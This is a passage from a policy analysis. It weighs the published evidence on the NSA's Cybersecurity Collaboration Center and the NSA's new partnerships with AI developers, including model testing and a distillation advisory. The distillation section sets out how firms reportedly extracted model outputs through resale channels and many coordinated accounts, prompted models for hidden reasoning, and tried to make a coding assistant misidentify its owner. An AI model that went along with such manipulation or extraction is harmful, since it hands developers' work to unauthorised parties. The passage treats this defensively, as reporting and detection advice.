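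A blocked lookup therefore doesn't always mean a prevented intrusion. If malware made the lookup, the intruder had already gotten in, and the filter only cut off one line of communication. If an employee clicked a bad link, the filter may have prevented an infection, or the company's antivirus software might have caught it anyway. Sometimes the domain is harmless and was listed by mistake. Occasionally a block may prevent the theft of weapon plans, but it still adds only one to the total.

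The NSA's 94% share of these blocks is high mainly because the commercial lists produced so few for the European suppliers, about 10,000 per company, when the program-wide average was in the millions. The agency may have left routine junk out of the European count. NSA indicators produced about 160,000 blocks per European supplier, not far above the rate for the whole program, where blocks from NSA indicators rose from 20 million in the 2023 review to more than 140 million by November 2024. That increase is roughly 120,000 for each of 1,000 companies.

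The program's totals also contradict each other. The NSA reported 10 billion blocks in 2023 but 4 billion in a November 2024 leaflet, and a running total can't fall. A leaflet reprinted in the 2023 review has 1 billion on one side and 10 billion on the other. Elsewhere in that review, the NSA describes the 10 billion as domains "processed and/or blocked". But the filter was handling close to 100 million lookups a day in 2022, so it would have processed 10 billion in little more than three months. A 2023 total of 1 billion would fit the other years' figures much better.

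Reported daily traffic fell from close to 100 million lookups in 2022 to 70 million in May 2024, even though the center grew from about 150 enrolled companies to several times as many. A few large companies may have left, or the NSA may have changed how it counts.

The company that runs the filter compiled the 2024 statistics, but the NSA said in May 2024 that it also receives DNS data from the service and runs its own analyses. It could therefore publish how many companies had at least one infected machine and how many of those machines were cleaned, which would be more useful than a count of billions of blocks.

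### Vulnerabilities found, and vulnerabilities fixed

The fiscal 2024 review has a similar headline number for automated penetration testing. A small pilot found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities, but the NSA didn't say how many companies took part. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reported later figures from Bailey Bickley of the CCC, who said the program found 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 companies in its first year, an average of 250 each. At that rate the pilot would have covered about 100 companies, but if it covered only 20, the average would have been about 1,250.

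A company's vulnerability count can be higher because it has more computers, since the same unpatched program on 50 laptops can count 50 times. Many of the vulnerabilities are also useful only to someone already inside the network. A company with 1,250 vulnerabilities therefore isn't necessarily five times easier to break into than one with 250. Without a count from similar companies outside the program, nobody can tell whether 250 is a lot.

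In one of Bickley's examples, the software took five minutes to reach a file share at a research company that had joined in January 2025. The share held more than three million files, including very sensitive information about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Fixing that one flaw was probably worth more than fixing thousands of minor ones.

The number of vulnerabilities fixed is closer to a measure of outcomes than the number found. Bickley said the companies had mitigated more than 70% of the vulnerabilities and had patched much faster than the industry standard. Horizon3.ai's figures are lower. Its *NodeZero Federal* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the company's tests had exploited more than 17,000 critical weaknesses at over 500 participants, who had mitigated about 5,000 of them, or 29%. They had mitigated about 26,000 weaknesses of all severities. But 70% of Bickley's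 50,000 is 35,000, so her 200 companies would have fixed more than all 500 participants did. She may have counted every flaw the software noticed, while Horizon3.ai counted only those it had exploited.

According to *NodeZero Federal* (2026), the program had grown to more than 700 participants by May 2026, short of the 1,000 that Antani had predicted for 2025. The running totals had reached 29,000 critical weaknesses exploited and 15,000 mitigated, or 52%. Over the previous year, the number still open rose from about 12,000 to 14,000, but the number per participant fell from about 24 to 20. This is probably the best evidence of improvement in any of the published figures, although it comes from the company selling the product.

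On its page about the program, *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*, Horizon3.ai quotes Antani as saying that participants closed 71% of critical findings within 30 days. That is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 52%. Some of the open weaknesses may have been only a few weeks old, or companies may have fixed them without rerunning the test to confirm the fix.

The company's claim of saving $696 million deserves much less weight. It assumes that human testers would have needed 12 hours for each of the software's 290,000 hours, at $200 an hour. The claimed saving is nearly $1 million per participant, and few small suppliers would have spent that much on testing.

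### Which figures come closest to outcomes, and what is missing?

Two other figures from the 2023 review are more useful than simple counts. When foreign hackers start exploiting a known flaw, the center warns participants that have it. It sent more than 550 such notices, and 80% of the recipients responded. The NSA took this as proof that companies were fixing problems before a break-in, but a company can respond without fixing the flaw. The review would have been more convincing if it had reported what share of companies patched and how long they took.

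The other figure concerns Citrix servers, which let employees connect to office systems from elsewhere. The center's scans helped uncover a Chinese campaign that used a flaw in these servers, and the NSA published a warning on the day Citrix released its patch. Independent researchers found that within days the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries had dropped by almost 25%. This is a real change in security, but administrators would have installed many of those patches anyway, and about three-quarters of the vulnerable servers were still unpatched.

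Several things are missing from all the reviews:

- **Baselines.** The NSA hasn't published how often hackers broke into these companies before they joined, or how quickly the companies used to patch.
- **Time to warning.** The center's first chief said information reached partners in minutes or hours, but the agency has never given a median, or the share of warnings that arrived after the break-in.
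- **False alarms.** A filter that blocks a supplier's legitimate website costs a small company time and perhaps an order. The NSA counts its blocks but not its mistakes.
- **Departures.** The partner totals only go up. It is unclear whether a company that turned off the filter two years ago is still in them.
- **Intrusions.** No review compares break-ins at participating companies with break-ins at similar companies that stayed out.

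The NSA probably has some of this information. It said in 2022 that the center tracked key performance indicators monthly and quarterly, but it didn't publish them. Morgan Adamski, then the center's chief, added that the agency gets feedback "directly from our adversaries" through its signals intelligence. For example, the NSA may intercept hackers complaining that a company has blocked their new server. That would be excellent evidence, and almost no other defender could collect it, but publishing it would reveal what the agency can intercept.

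In 2023 the center also began four 12-month pilots, partly to measure whether each service was effective against foreign states. They covered cloud security, threat hunting, phishing protection and penetration testing. Only penetration testing became a regular service, and there are apparently no public results for the other three. The center may have dropped them because they didn't work well, but the results would still help a supplier that is considering buying something similar.

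### How does DCISE compare?

The Pentagon has a separate sharing program for defense suppliers, the Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE), run by its Cyber Crime Center. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reports that DCISE had 1,300 member companies in May 2026 and had just resumed admitting new ones after a brief pause. The CCC had reached about the same size in fiscal 2024. A company can belong to both, so the two memberships can't be added together.

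| | CCC | DCISE |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over 1,300 partners in fiscal 2024 | 1,300 members in May 2026 |
| Direct contact | About 35,000 analytic exchanges in fiscal 2024 | 26 analyst meetings and outreach sessions with individual companies in 2025 |
| Threat reports | "Hundreds" in total by November 2024 | 1,296 in 2025 |
| Indicators | "Hundreds" a week from the NSA to the DNS filter in 2023 | 170,503 in 2025 |
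| Reports of break-ins | Voluntary | Receives the reports that Pentagon contracts require |

The DCISE figures for 2025 come from DC3's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). DCISE's indicators average almost 3,300 a week, several times what the NSA was feeding into its filter, but the CCC also shares indicators through other channels and hasn't published a total. The CCC seems far ahead on contact, with 27 exchanges per partner compared with one DCISE session for every 50 members. However, DCISE counted meetings and outreach sessions, while the NSA may have been counting conversations on Slack.

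Host reports that up to 95% of DCISE's threat data is unique compared with commercial sources. That is a best case, and unique data isn't always useful. Still, a supplier deciding whether to pay for intelligence would want to know how much of the free data is new, and the NSA has published no similar figure for the reports it sends to companies.

The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that the NSA doesn't require participants to report break-ins to the CCC, while DCISE is the Pentagon's single collection point for the reports that contracts require. The CCC therefore can't count all the intrusions among its members. Someone with access to both the CCC's enrollment list and the DCISE reports could check whether participants had fewer break-ins than similar companies.

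The comparison could mislead because companies that sign up may already take security more seriously, or may have joined because foreign hackers were targeting them. A company with better tools may also notice and report more break-ins. An analyst could partly correct for these problems by comparing each company's reports before and after it joined, and by looking separately at intrusions that outsiders discovered.

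## Has anyone outside the NSA tested whether the forums improve security?

Apparently nobody outside the NSA has published a test of whether the Enduring Security Framework (ESF) or the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) makes companies harder to break into. Inspectors general have mostly checked whether agencies followed the rules for sharing information. The closest thing to a test is a Carnegie Mellon University study, which had mixed results for an earlier program that also gave defense companies NSA intelligence.

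### What the inspectors general examined

The NSA's inspector general is probably in the best position to evaluate the forums, because it reports to Congress and can read classified records. It publishes an unclassified summary of its work every six months. The seven summaries for October 2021 to March 2024 and October 2024 to September 2025 appear to list no evaluation of the ESF or the CCC. They don't cover the center's first ten months, April to September 2024, or the past year.

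A classified evaluation may exist. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), the classified version described completed and ongoing work that the public version left out. Some public entries are also too vague to show what was evaluated. For example, NSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an "Evaluation of NSA Processes" that found room for improvement, but doesn't name the processes.

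One evaluation covered work close to the CCC's. After the SolarWinds hack, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security set out to assess their agencies' responses, including how well the agencies shared information with the people who needed it. The project was under way by March 2022. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) gives what appears to be the result in two sentences. The office had no concerns about the NSA's actions connected with the attack, but it found possible improvements to the agency's "policies, procedures, and methods regarding cybersecurity information".

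That is a mild finding about an attack the NSA had missed, since an agency can follow its own procedures and still fail to warn anyone. The CCC also opened in the month the hack became public, so much of the conduct under review probably predates the center.

A separate audit of whether the hackers had gotten into the NSA's own systems found no compromise, according to NSA Office of the Inspector General (2023). But in 2025 an outside accounting firm concluded that the NSA's overall information security program did not meet the government's definition of "effective". That matters to a company thinking of giving the agency a list of its own weaknesses, though it has no bearing on whether the CCC helps suppliers.

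The Pentagon's inspector general audited information sharing in 2018, two years before the CCC opened. According to MeriTalk's *DoD IG Chides Agency on CISA Cyber Threat Sharing Steps*, the audit covered the NSA and three other organizations, and none had met all the requirements of the 2015 information-sharing act. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center had failed to check whether 5 of 32 sampled people from companies held security clearances, and it removed 429 users from its sharing system during the audit. The public summary in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* describes failings at three of the organizations and redacts another finding, which probably concerns the NSA.

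Seven inspectors general also report jointly every two years on how their departments and the intelligence agencies carry out the act. Their *Joint Report Implementation Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 2015* covers 2019 and 2020, and the CCC existed only for the last few weeks of that period. Under the law, the inspectors assess policies, classification and barriers to sharing, and a department could do well on all of these without preventing any intrusions.

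### Studies of similar things

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has studied the security of defense suppliers but apparently not the NSA's forums. In 2022 it studied how the Pentagon handles cyber incidents. HSToday reported that officials told GAO they had not yet decided whether to share incidents that security providers detect at defense companies with all stakeholders. GAO has also examined the Pentagon's mandatory program for certifying contractors' security. Neither study evaluated the CCC's voluntary services.

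The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) looked more directly at companies' defenses. It checked whether universities and companies doing military research had the controls to protect sensitive data from hackers and insiders. It didn't compare CCC members with anyone else, but it shows that government auditors can examine security at private contractors.

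Congress has ordered some assessments too. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 told the Pentagon to study whether to set up programs to share threat information with suppliers and to hunt for intruders in their networks. A later law required an audit of AI at the NSA. The audit, which covered AI for collecting and analyzing intelligence, found that the agency could strengthen its governance of the technology. It did not assess the AI Security Center's work with companies.

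*Unclassified and Secure*, a RAND study, proposed giving small defense firms free or discounted security tools, much as the CCC now does. It argues for the idea but offers no evidence about the CCC's version.

*Under the Radar* (2014), by the cybersecurity policy scholar Susan Landau, is probably the best-known academic study of the NSA's work with private companies. It is a history of the agency's efforts to secure private communications. Landau thought Google was sensible to ask the NSA for help after the Chinese break-in, because no other agency had the necessary expertise. But she did not measure whether companies that got the agency's help had fewer break-ins, and the article came out six years before the CCC opened.

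### The Carnegie Mellon study

In 2011 the Pentagon began a 90-day pilot with about 20 defense companies. The government gave the companies or their internet providers classified "signatures", patterns that identify malicious traffic, to use in filtering incoming and outgoing traffic. About halfway through, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said the pilot had already shown "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

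The Pentagon then had Carnegie Mellon researchers study the pilot. Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* reports that internet providers could be trusted with the NSA's data, that the government didn't need to monitor private networks itself, and that companies with weaker defenses could particularly benefit. The researchers also found deficiencies in how the government had carried out the pilot. The Washington Post reported that of the 52 cases of malicious activity the pilot detected, only two were detected using NSA data that the companies didn't already have.

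Lynn's figures and the researchers' could both be right. A signature can be new to a company and never match anything in its traffic, and the company's other defenses might have stopped a blocked attempt anyway. Two cases out of 52 is still a disappointing result for classified intelligence, unless those two were unusually serious.

The result is also old. General Alexander, then head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, acknowledged early shortcomings and said the government had applied the lessons, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better*. The CCC shares information faster and serves many small suppliers with little intelligence of their own, so the NSA's data may well add more today. But the researchers were right to ask how much the NSA added to what companies already knew, and no comparable figure is public for the CCC.

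### What testimony can show

Most of the remaining evidence comes from people who run the forums or take part in them. Six weeks into the DNS filter pilot, Anne Neuberger said the agency could "certainly see that secure DNS has an impact", but didn't say how many companies were taking part, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020). Rob Joyce later said that combining companies' information with signals intelligence had led to "some pretty big activities to disrupt at scale", Defense Daily reported.

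Testimony like this is good evidence that the exchanges took place. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade was speaking from his own experience when he described trading leads with NSA analysts, and a busy researcher would probably have stopped replying if he got nothing in return. Several such accounts from rival companies would make it hard to argue that the exchanges are worthless.

They still wouldn't show how typical those exchanges are, or what would have happened without them. Companies that found the CCC useless have little reason to give interviews about it, and those that stay have a commercial reason to remain on good terms with the agency. Former officials are defending their own work, as in the claim that the ESF saved millions of computers from an imminent attack. An admission such as Alexander's deserves more weight, because he had nothing to gain by making it.

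### Why members could look safer when they aren't

If the NSA published the shares of CCC members and other suppliers that suffered a break-in last year, comparing them could easily mislead, because careful companies are probably more likely to join. The NSA describes the barrier to entry as very low, but someone at the company has to care enough about security to send the email.

Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, of which 400 are careful and each have a 5% chance of a break-in each year, while 600 are careless and each have a 20% chance. Suppose also that 60% of the careful suppliers and 10% of the careless ones join the CCC, and that its services have no effect.

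| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected break-ins | Break-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 240 | 60 | 24 | 8% |
| Nonmembers | 160 | 540 | 116 | 16.6% |

Members suffer break-ins at less than half the rate of nonmembers, even though the services prevented nothing. If companies join mainly because hackers are already targeting them, the bias instead makes the services look less effective than they are.

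Better detection can also make reported break-ins rise while actual break-ins fall. Say 300 suppliers have 60 break-ins a year but notice only 15. They join the CCC, which cuts the number of break-ins to 30 and helps them notice 24. Reported break-ins have gone up by 60%, and a congressional committee looking only at the reports might cut the program's budget.

Prevented attacks are harder still to count, because they usually leave no trace, except perhaps in the NSA's classified intercepts.

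Some of the benefits reach companies outside the program, such as the customers of a security vendor that acts on an NSA tip, so comparing members with nonmembers would understate the program's effect. For the ESF, a comparison may be impossible, because once the big manufacturers build a protection into all their new computers, there is hardly anyone left to compare with.

### How Britain measured a similar program

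Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, which combines spying and protection like the NSA. In 2016 and 2017 the centre introduced a set of free services called Active Cyber Defence. They include a DNS filter for public bodies, checks on email and websites, and a takedown service, in which a contractor finds fraudulent websites and asks their hosting companies to remove them.

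The takedown service is the easiest to evaluate, because anyone can see whether a website is still up. In a report on the first year, the centre said that the median lifetime of a site impersonating the British government had fallen from 42 hours to 10. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017. The share is more informative than a count because it accounts for worldwide changes in phishing, but it doesn't show how many criminals moved their sites to another country.

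Tim Stevens and colleagues at King's College London then reviewed the program in *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019). They took a favorable view of its results in the public sector and argued for extending it to private companies. They relied heavily on the centre's own data, so they were mostly checking and interpreting official measurements. Outsiders have been able to do even less for the CCC, because the NSA has mostly published totals, while the British centre published results such as how long a fraudulent site stayed online.

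The British figures compare before and after, with no control group. University researchers have run a stronger test of one thing the CCC does, warning organizations about known flaws. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, became public in April 2014, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and randomly divided their operators into two groups (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). They warned one group more than a week before the other. Before the second group was warned, about 40% of the first group began patching, compared with 27% of the second. Because the groups were assigned randomly, the difference is very unlikely to come from one group being more careful.

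### A test the CCC could run

The same method would work for the CCC's free services. The center could use a lottery to start half of the eligible small suppliers immediately and the other half a year later, instead of enrolling them as they apply. The automated penetration tests reached suppliers gradually anyway, so a lottery would mainly change the order in which suppliers received them.

It would be wrong to let attackers steal from a company in the waiting group for the sake of an experiment, so the center should keep sending urgent warnings to both groups when it learns of an attack in progress. Warning both groups would make the services look somewhat less effective than they are, but the test would still measure what a supplier gains from signing up.

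An inspector general should run the comparison, and the Pentagon's is a better choice than the NSA's because it is independent of the agency and has experience auditing contractors. The companies would agree to take part when they apply. The auditors would then collect three kinds of results:

- **Break-ins.** At the end of the year, the same outside team would search for intruders at companies in both groups, without knowing which group a company was in. This avoids counting only the break-ins that companies happened to notice. It would also be the most expensive part.
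- **Patching.** Scanners would check from the internet how quickly each company fixed its most serious visible flaw.
- **Official reports.** The incident reports that suppliers must file with DC3, the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, would be cheap to use but would miss any break-in that a company didn't detect.

The auditors should compare all the companies assigned to start immediately with all those assigned to wait, including companies that signed up but never turned anything on. If they dropped the inactive companies, they would again be comparing careful companies with everyone else.

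The main difficulty is enrolling enough companies. If 10% of small suppliers have a break-in each year and the services cut that to 5%, the test would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The CCC added roughly 400 companies to its free services in fiscal 2024, so at that pace enrollment would take about two years. If the services reduced break-ins only from 4% to 3%, each group would need about 5,300 companies, which is unrealistic.

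Patching is easier to study. Fewer than 400 companies in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that fix their worst visible flaw within 30 days. Faster patching doesn't guarantee fewer break-ins, but it would be a reasonable outcome to measure first. The inspector general could publish the totals for each group without naming a company or revealing any intelligence.

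A lottery wouldn't work for the large partners, because there are too few of them and the NSA needs particular companies for particular threats. For them, the inspector general could randomly sample, say, 200 of the 35,000 analytic exchanges the center counts in a year. The auditors would ask each company whether it already had the information, whether it used it, and whether it found an intruder as a result.

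## What is the NSA offering AI developers?

The NSA is offering AI developers much of the help it gives defense suppliers, such as testing their defenses and warning them about foreign hackers. It has added help with screening staff and guarding data centers. The current offer dates from June 2026, and the agency hasn't announced which companies have accepted it.

The NSA also tests developers' models and uses them in its own work. Neither role makes it harder to steal from a developer, but officials tend to describe both, along with the NSA's security help, as partnership.

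### The AI Security Center

General Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. A recent NSA study had found a "clear need" to focus on AI security, Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The study identified protecting models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*.

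The agency apparently never published the study, so outsiders can't tell whether it described actual thefts. Nakasone's wording suggests it was mostly a forecast, since he said the NSA expected adversaries to "begin to explore and exploit" weaknesses in American AI systems. By December 2026 the agency was saying that "foreign intelligence services are actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

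Nakasone promised that the center would help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. He didn't say who would lead it or how large it would be. According to the NSA, the center planned guidance on subjects including data security, model security, testing and incident response. Model security is the most relevant of these to the theft of weights, and the center has so far covered it mainly in its 2024 deployment paper.

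A year after the announcement, the center was approaching a few AI companies. Kristina Walter, then chief of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC), wouldn't name them, but she told The Washington Times (2024) that she wanted "quality over quantity" and would choose the companies with the most effect on national security. The NSA would tell them what it knew about foreign states attacking or misusing AI systems, so that the companies could shut the activity down.

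Nakasone had by then retired from the NSA and joined OpenAI's board. Walter said her team had not dealt with him "in his capacity on the board." She also said the center's work with companies had no part in American hacking operations, and that foreign states were attacking its partners whether or not they worked with the NSA.

Walter planned to publish advisories jointly with AI companies, but the NSA's main AI papers so far appear under the names of government agencies. Developers may have contributed privately.

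The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, but little else about it seems to have changed. Its page on the NSA website still defines its field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing," a phrase Nakasone used in 2023. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the government's new term more aspirational than accurate. The NSA's reorganization could affect the center more than the new name did, because the center could plausibly end up in either the cybersecurity mission center or the AI mission center.

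The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill of June 2025, would have required the center to go beyond general guidance and write an "AI security playbook" for defending the most advanced models against theft by foreign states. Congress put a version of that requirement in the intelligence authorization for fiscal 2026, which became law with the annual defense act in December 2025. The playbook is meant to identify weak points at developers and their data centers, and the parts of an AI system that would help a rival most. If the center has finished the playbook, it apparently hasn't released a public version.

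### Three roles

The NSA's current dealings with AI developers are based mainly on an executive order of June 2, 2026 and a presidential memorandum issued three days later.

| Role | Main basis | What a developer gives | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the company | Memorandum, section 4(c) | Reports of suspicious activity and, for some services, a view of its own weaknesses | Intelligence, testing, advice and possibly staff vetting |
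| Testing its models | Executive order, section 3 | Early access to an unreleased model | An assessment of the model's hacking ability, as far as the government shares it |
| Using its models | Memorandum, sections 2 and 4(a), and ordinary contracts | A working model | Payment |

A company could agree to one of these and refuse the others. A developer that sells nothing to the government might still want warnings about hackers. Another might sell the NSA a model but prefer to hire private firms to defend its network.

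### The help on offer

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. They were to work through the AI Security Center, and the deadline was October 3. The memorandum lists six kinds of help, which the agencies "may" include:

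- **Threat intelligence.** The center could warn a developer about a hacking group's servers, methods or intended targets, as the CCC already does for its large partners.
- **Joint red-team exercises.** In a red-team exercise, friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Government and company testers might try to steal a model's weights from a test network, or trick the model into revealing information it should withhold.
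- **Personnel vetting.** The government could help check whether an applicant or employee has ties to a foreign intelligence service.
- **Joint security research.** This is for work that companies "cannot undertake alone." The memorandum gives no examples, but better ways to keep weights encrypted while a model is running might qualify.
- **Data center security.** This covers the buildings as well as the networks, so it could extend to guards, locks and the suppliers of equipment.
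- **Technical support like that for defense suppliers.** The four free services, including the DNS filter and the automated penetration tests, are the obvious candidates.

The last item could help developers that have no Pentagon contract, since the memorandum doesn't repeat the CCC's eligibility rules. But a presidential memorandum can't override the legal limits on the NSA's work with companies, so the agency's lawyers may have had to decide what support it could give these developers.

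Personnel vetting differs most from what the center already does. None of the CCC's free services involves investigating a company's employees, which is closer to the FBI's work. The memorandum doesn't assign the vetting to any one agency, so the NSA might contribute only what it has learned abroad. A developer would want to know which agency was checking its staff, what records it would keep, and whether an employee could challenge a mistake.

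The listed partnerships are also not guaranteed. The agencies can carry out the memorandum only with money that Congress provides, and companies can't sue if the agencies fail to help. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* notes that the program is voluntary.

The October deadline passed without a public list of partnerships. The best evidence that some exist is the December 8 statement, in which the NSA said that collaboration "ensures" that American companies' technology stays secure, according to The Straits Times. The program has no published results to support such a strong claim.

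### The distillation advisory

The NSA's most detailed public work on behalf of AI developers is about distillation, which the June memorandum mentions. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation.

The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, from American models since late 2024. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

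SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the methods. The companies bought access through gray-market resellers, known as "transfer stations," which charged a fraction of the official price and hid users' identities. The companies also opened many accounts with similar registration and payment details, then sent thousands or millions of queries on a single topic. DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, despite the developers' restrictions. A student model can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

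Some of the evidence is specific. MiniMax switched its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, and tried to convince Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun spread its sessions across employees' accounts. Moonshot drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The account of DeepSeek is harder to follow. The agencies linked its campaign to the models V3 and R1 and listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out, so answers from those two models could have improved only later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost "misleading" because it left out the cost of the distilled data. That criticism would apply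 to the original V3 only if DeepSeek had already distilled older models for it.

The agencies make a weaker claim about the Chinese government than about the companies. They judged that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns.

American developers had already made similar accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which might look like a busy programmer's usage. A developer can spot the campaign more easily by looking for many accounts that behave alike than by examining each account alone.

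The developers could find those patterns in their own records. They would have more trouble learning which Chinese model had been trained on the answers, so the NSA's intelligence may have helped most with that. The public accounts of the advisory don't show which information came from companies and which the agencies collected abroad.

It advises developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for groups of accounts that are active at the same times. It also recommends limiting how quickly one customer can send queries. A more unusual suggestion is to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example by shortening the model's reasoning or changing its style. The agencies advise against telling these customers, because they could then switch to new accounts.

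Secretly downgrading answers could hurt honest customers. A large company that sends millions of similar queries may look much like a distiller, and it would have no way to know why its answers had gotten worse. The agencies thought that safety researchers and outside evaluators should learn of any change, but a developer would first have to recognize those users.

The agencies also called for "effective information-sharing" among developers, cloud companies, resellers, the government and allies. This makes sense because a distiller blocked by one developer can move to another. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have, and the 2015 information-sharing act may not cover them.

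People also disagree about how much of this is wrong. Companies routinely distill their own models, and researchers distill other people's. CyberScoop points out that artists and authors are suing American developers, accusing them of training on copyrighted work without permission. Just Security argues that the government has its own interest here, because abilities taken from American models could reach China's military. That argument would justify the NSA's involvement even if a court found that the copying broke only a company's terms of use.

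### How the government would test a new model

The executive order of June 2 deals with a different danger, that someone will use an American model to attack computers. Suppose a developer is finishing a model that seems unusually good at hacking. Under the order, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the unfinished model qualifies as a "covered frontier model." It can skip this step, since the framework is voluntary.
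2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a set of tests with a threshold for concern. The agencies share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate."
3. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
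5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses. The order is particularly concerned with critical infrastructure.
6. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If the partners received the model on May 1, the government could have it from April 1, and the public might not get it until summer. A power company among the partners could use the extra weeks to search its own software for flaws with the model and fix them.

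The order doesn't explain what happens if the tests go badly. It gives the NSA director power to designate a model but not to delay one. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Under the order, a developer could still release a model after hearing that it was an extremely dangerous hacking tool, though a company that hopes to keep government contracts would probably heed the warning.

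The process also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. The designation itself gives a developer no extra protection for its weights.

The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead a significant choice. Because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and the public can't comment on the standard before the government adopts it. The firm also expects the voluntary terms to become harder to refuse as more developers accept them, since a company that stays out may then look careless. Foreign developers might hesitate to submit a model to an American spy agency.

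In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none and early access could be very valuable to a company.

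Both changes seem sensible. An outside check would take time, which matters when the government has only 30 days with a model, but the research centers could review the benchmark itself between releases.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House didn't release the document, the test measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Meanwhile, lawmakers were criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc," according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

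The White House told major developers in August that the program excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, DiMolfetta reported. An early test might matter most for these models, because a company can't take back the weights once people have downloaded them. If a model on the company's own servers turns out to be too good at hacking, the company can still restrict or withdraw it.

### What "access to all the models" means

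In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," and added that the agency would take advantage of it. DiMolfetta noted that access could mean sending questions to a model on a company's servers, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security testing.

Kosiba was speaking largely about the NSA's own use of AI. He said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades and was now trying more aggressively to obtain the newest models because of their abilities. He didn't say which models it was using or whether any developer had given it an unreleased system.

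The best-documented case involves Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company first withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was using versions of it experimentally. Current and former officials told the paper that the agency was using the model to test the defenses of American military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, a use unrelated to protecting Anthropic.

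The NSA had access to Anthropic's models under an exception, because the Pentagon and the company were in a legal dispute over limits on the models' military uses. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate argument over export controls.

The June memorandum is meant to prevent such interruptions. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It also tells them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or substantially change a model the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

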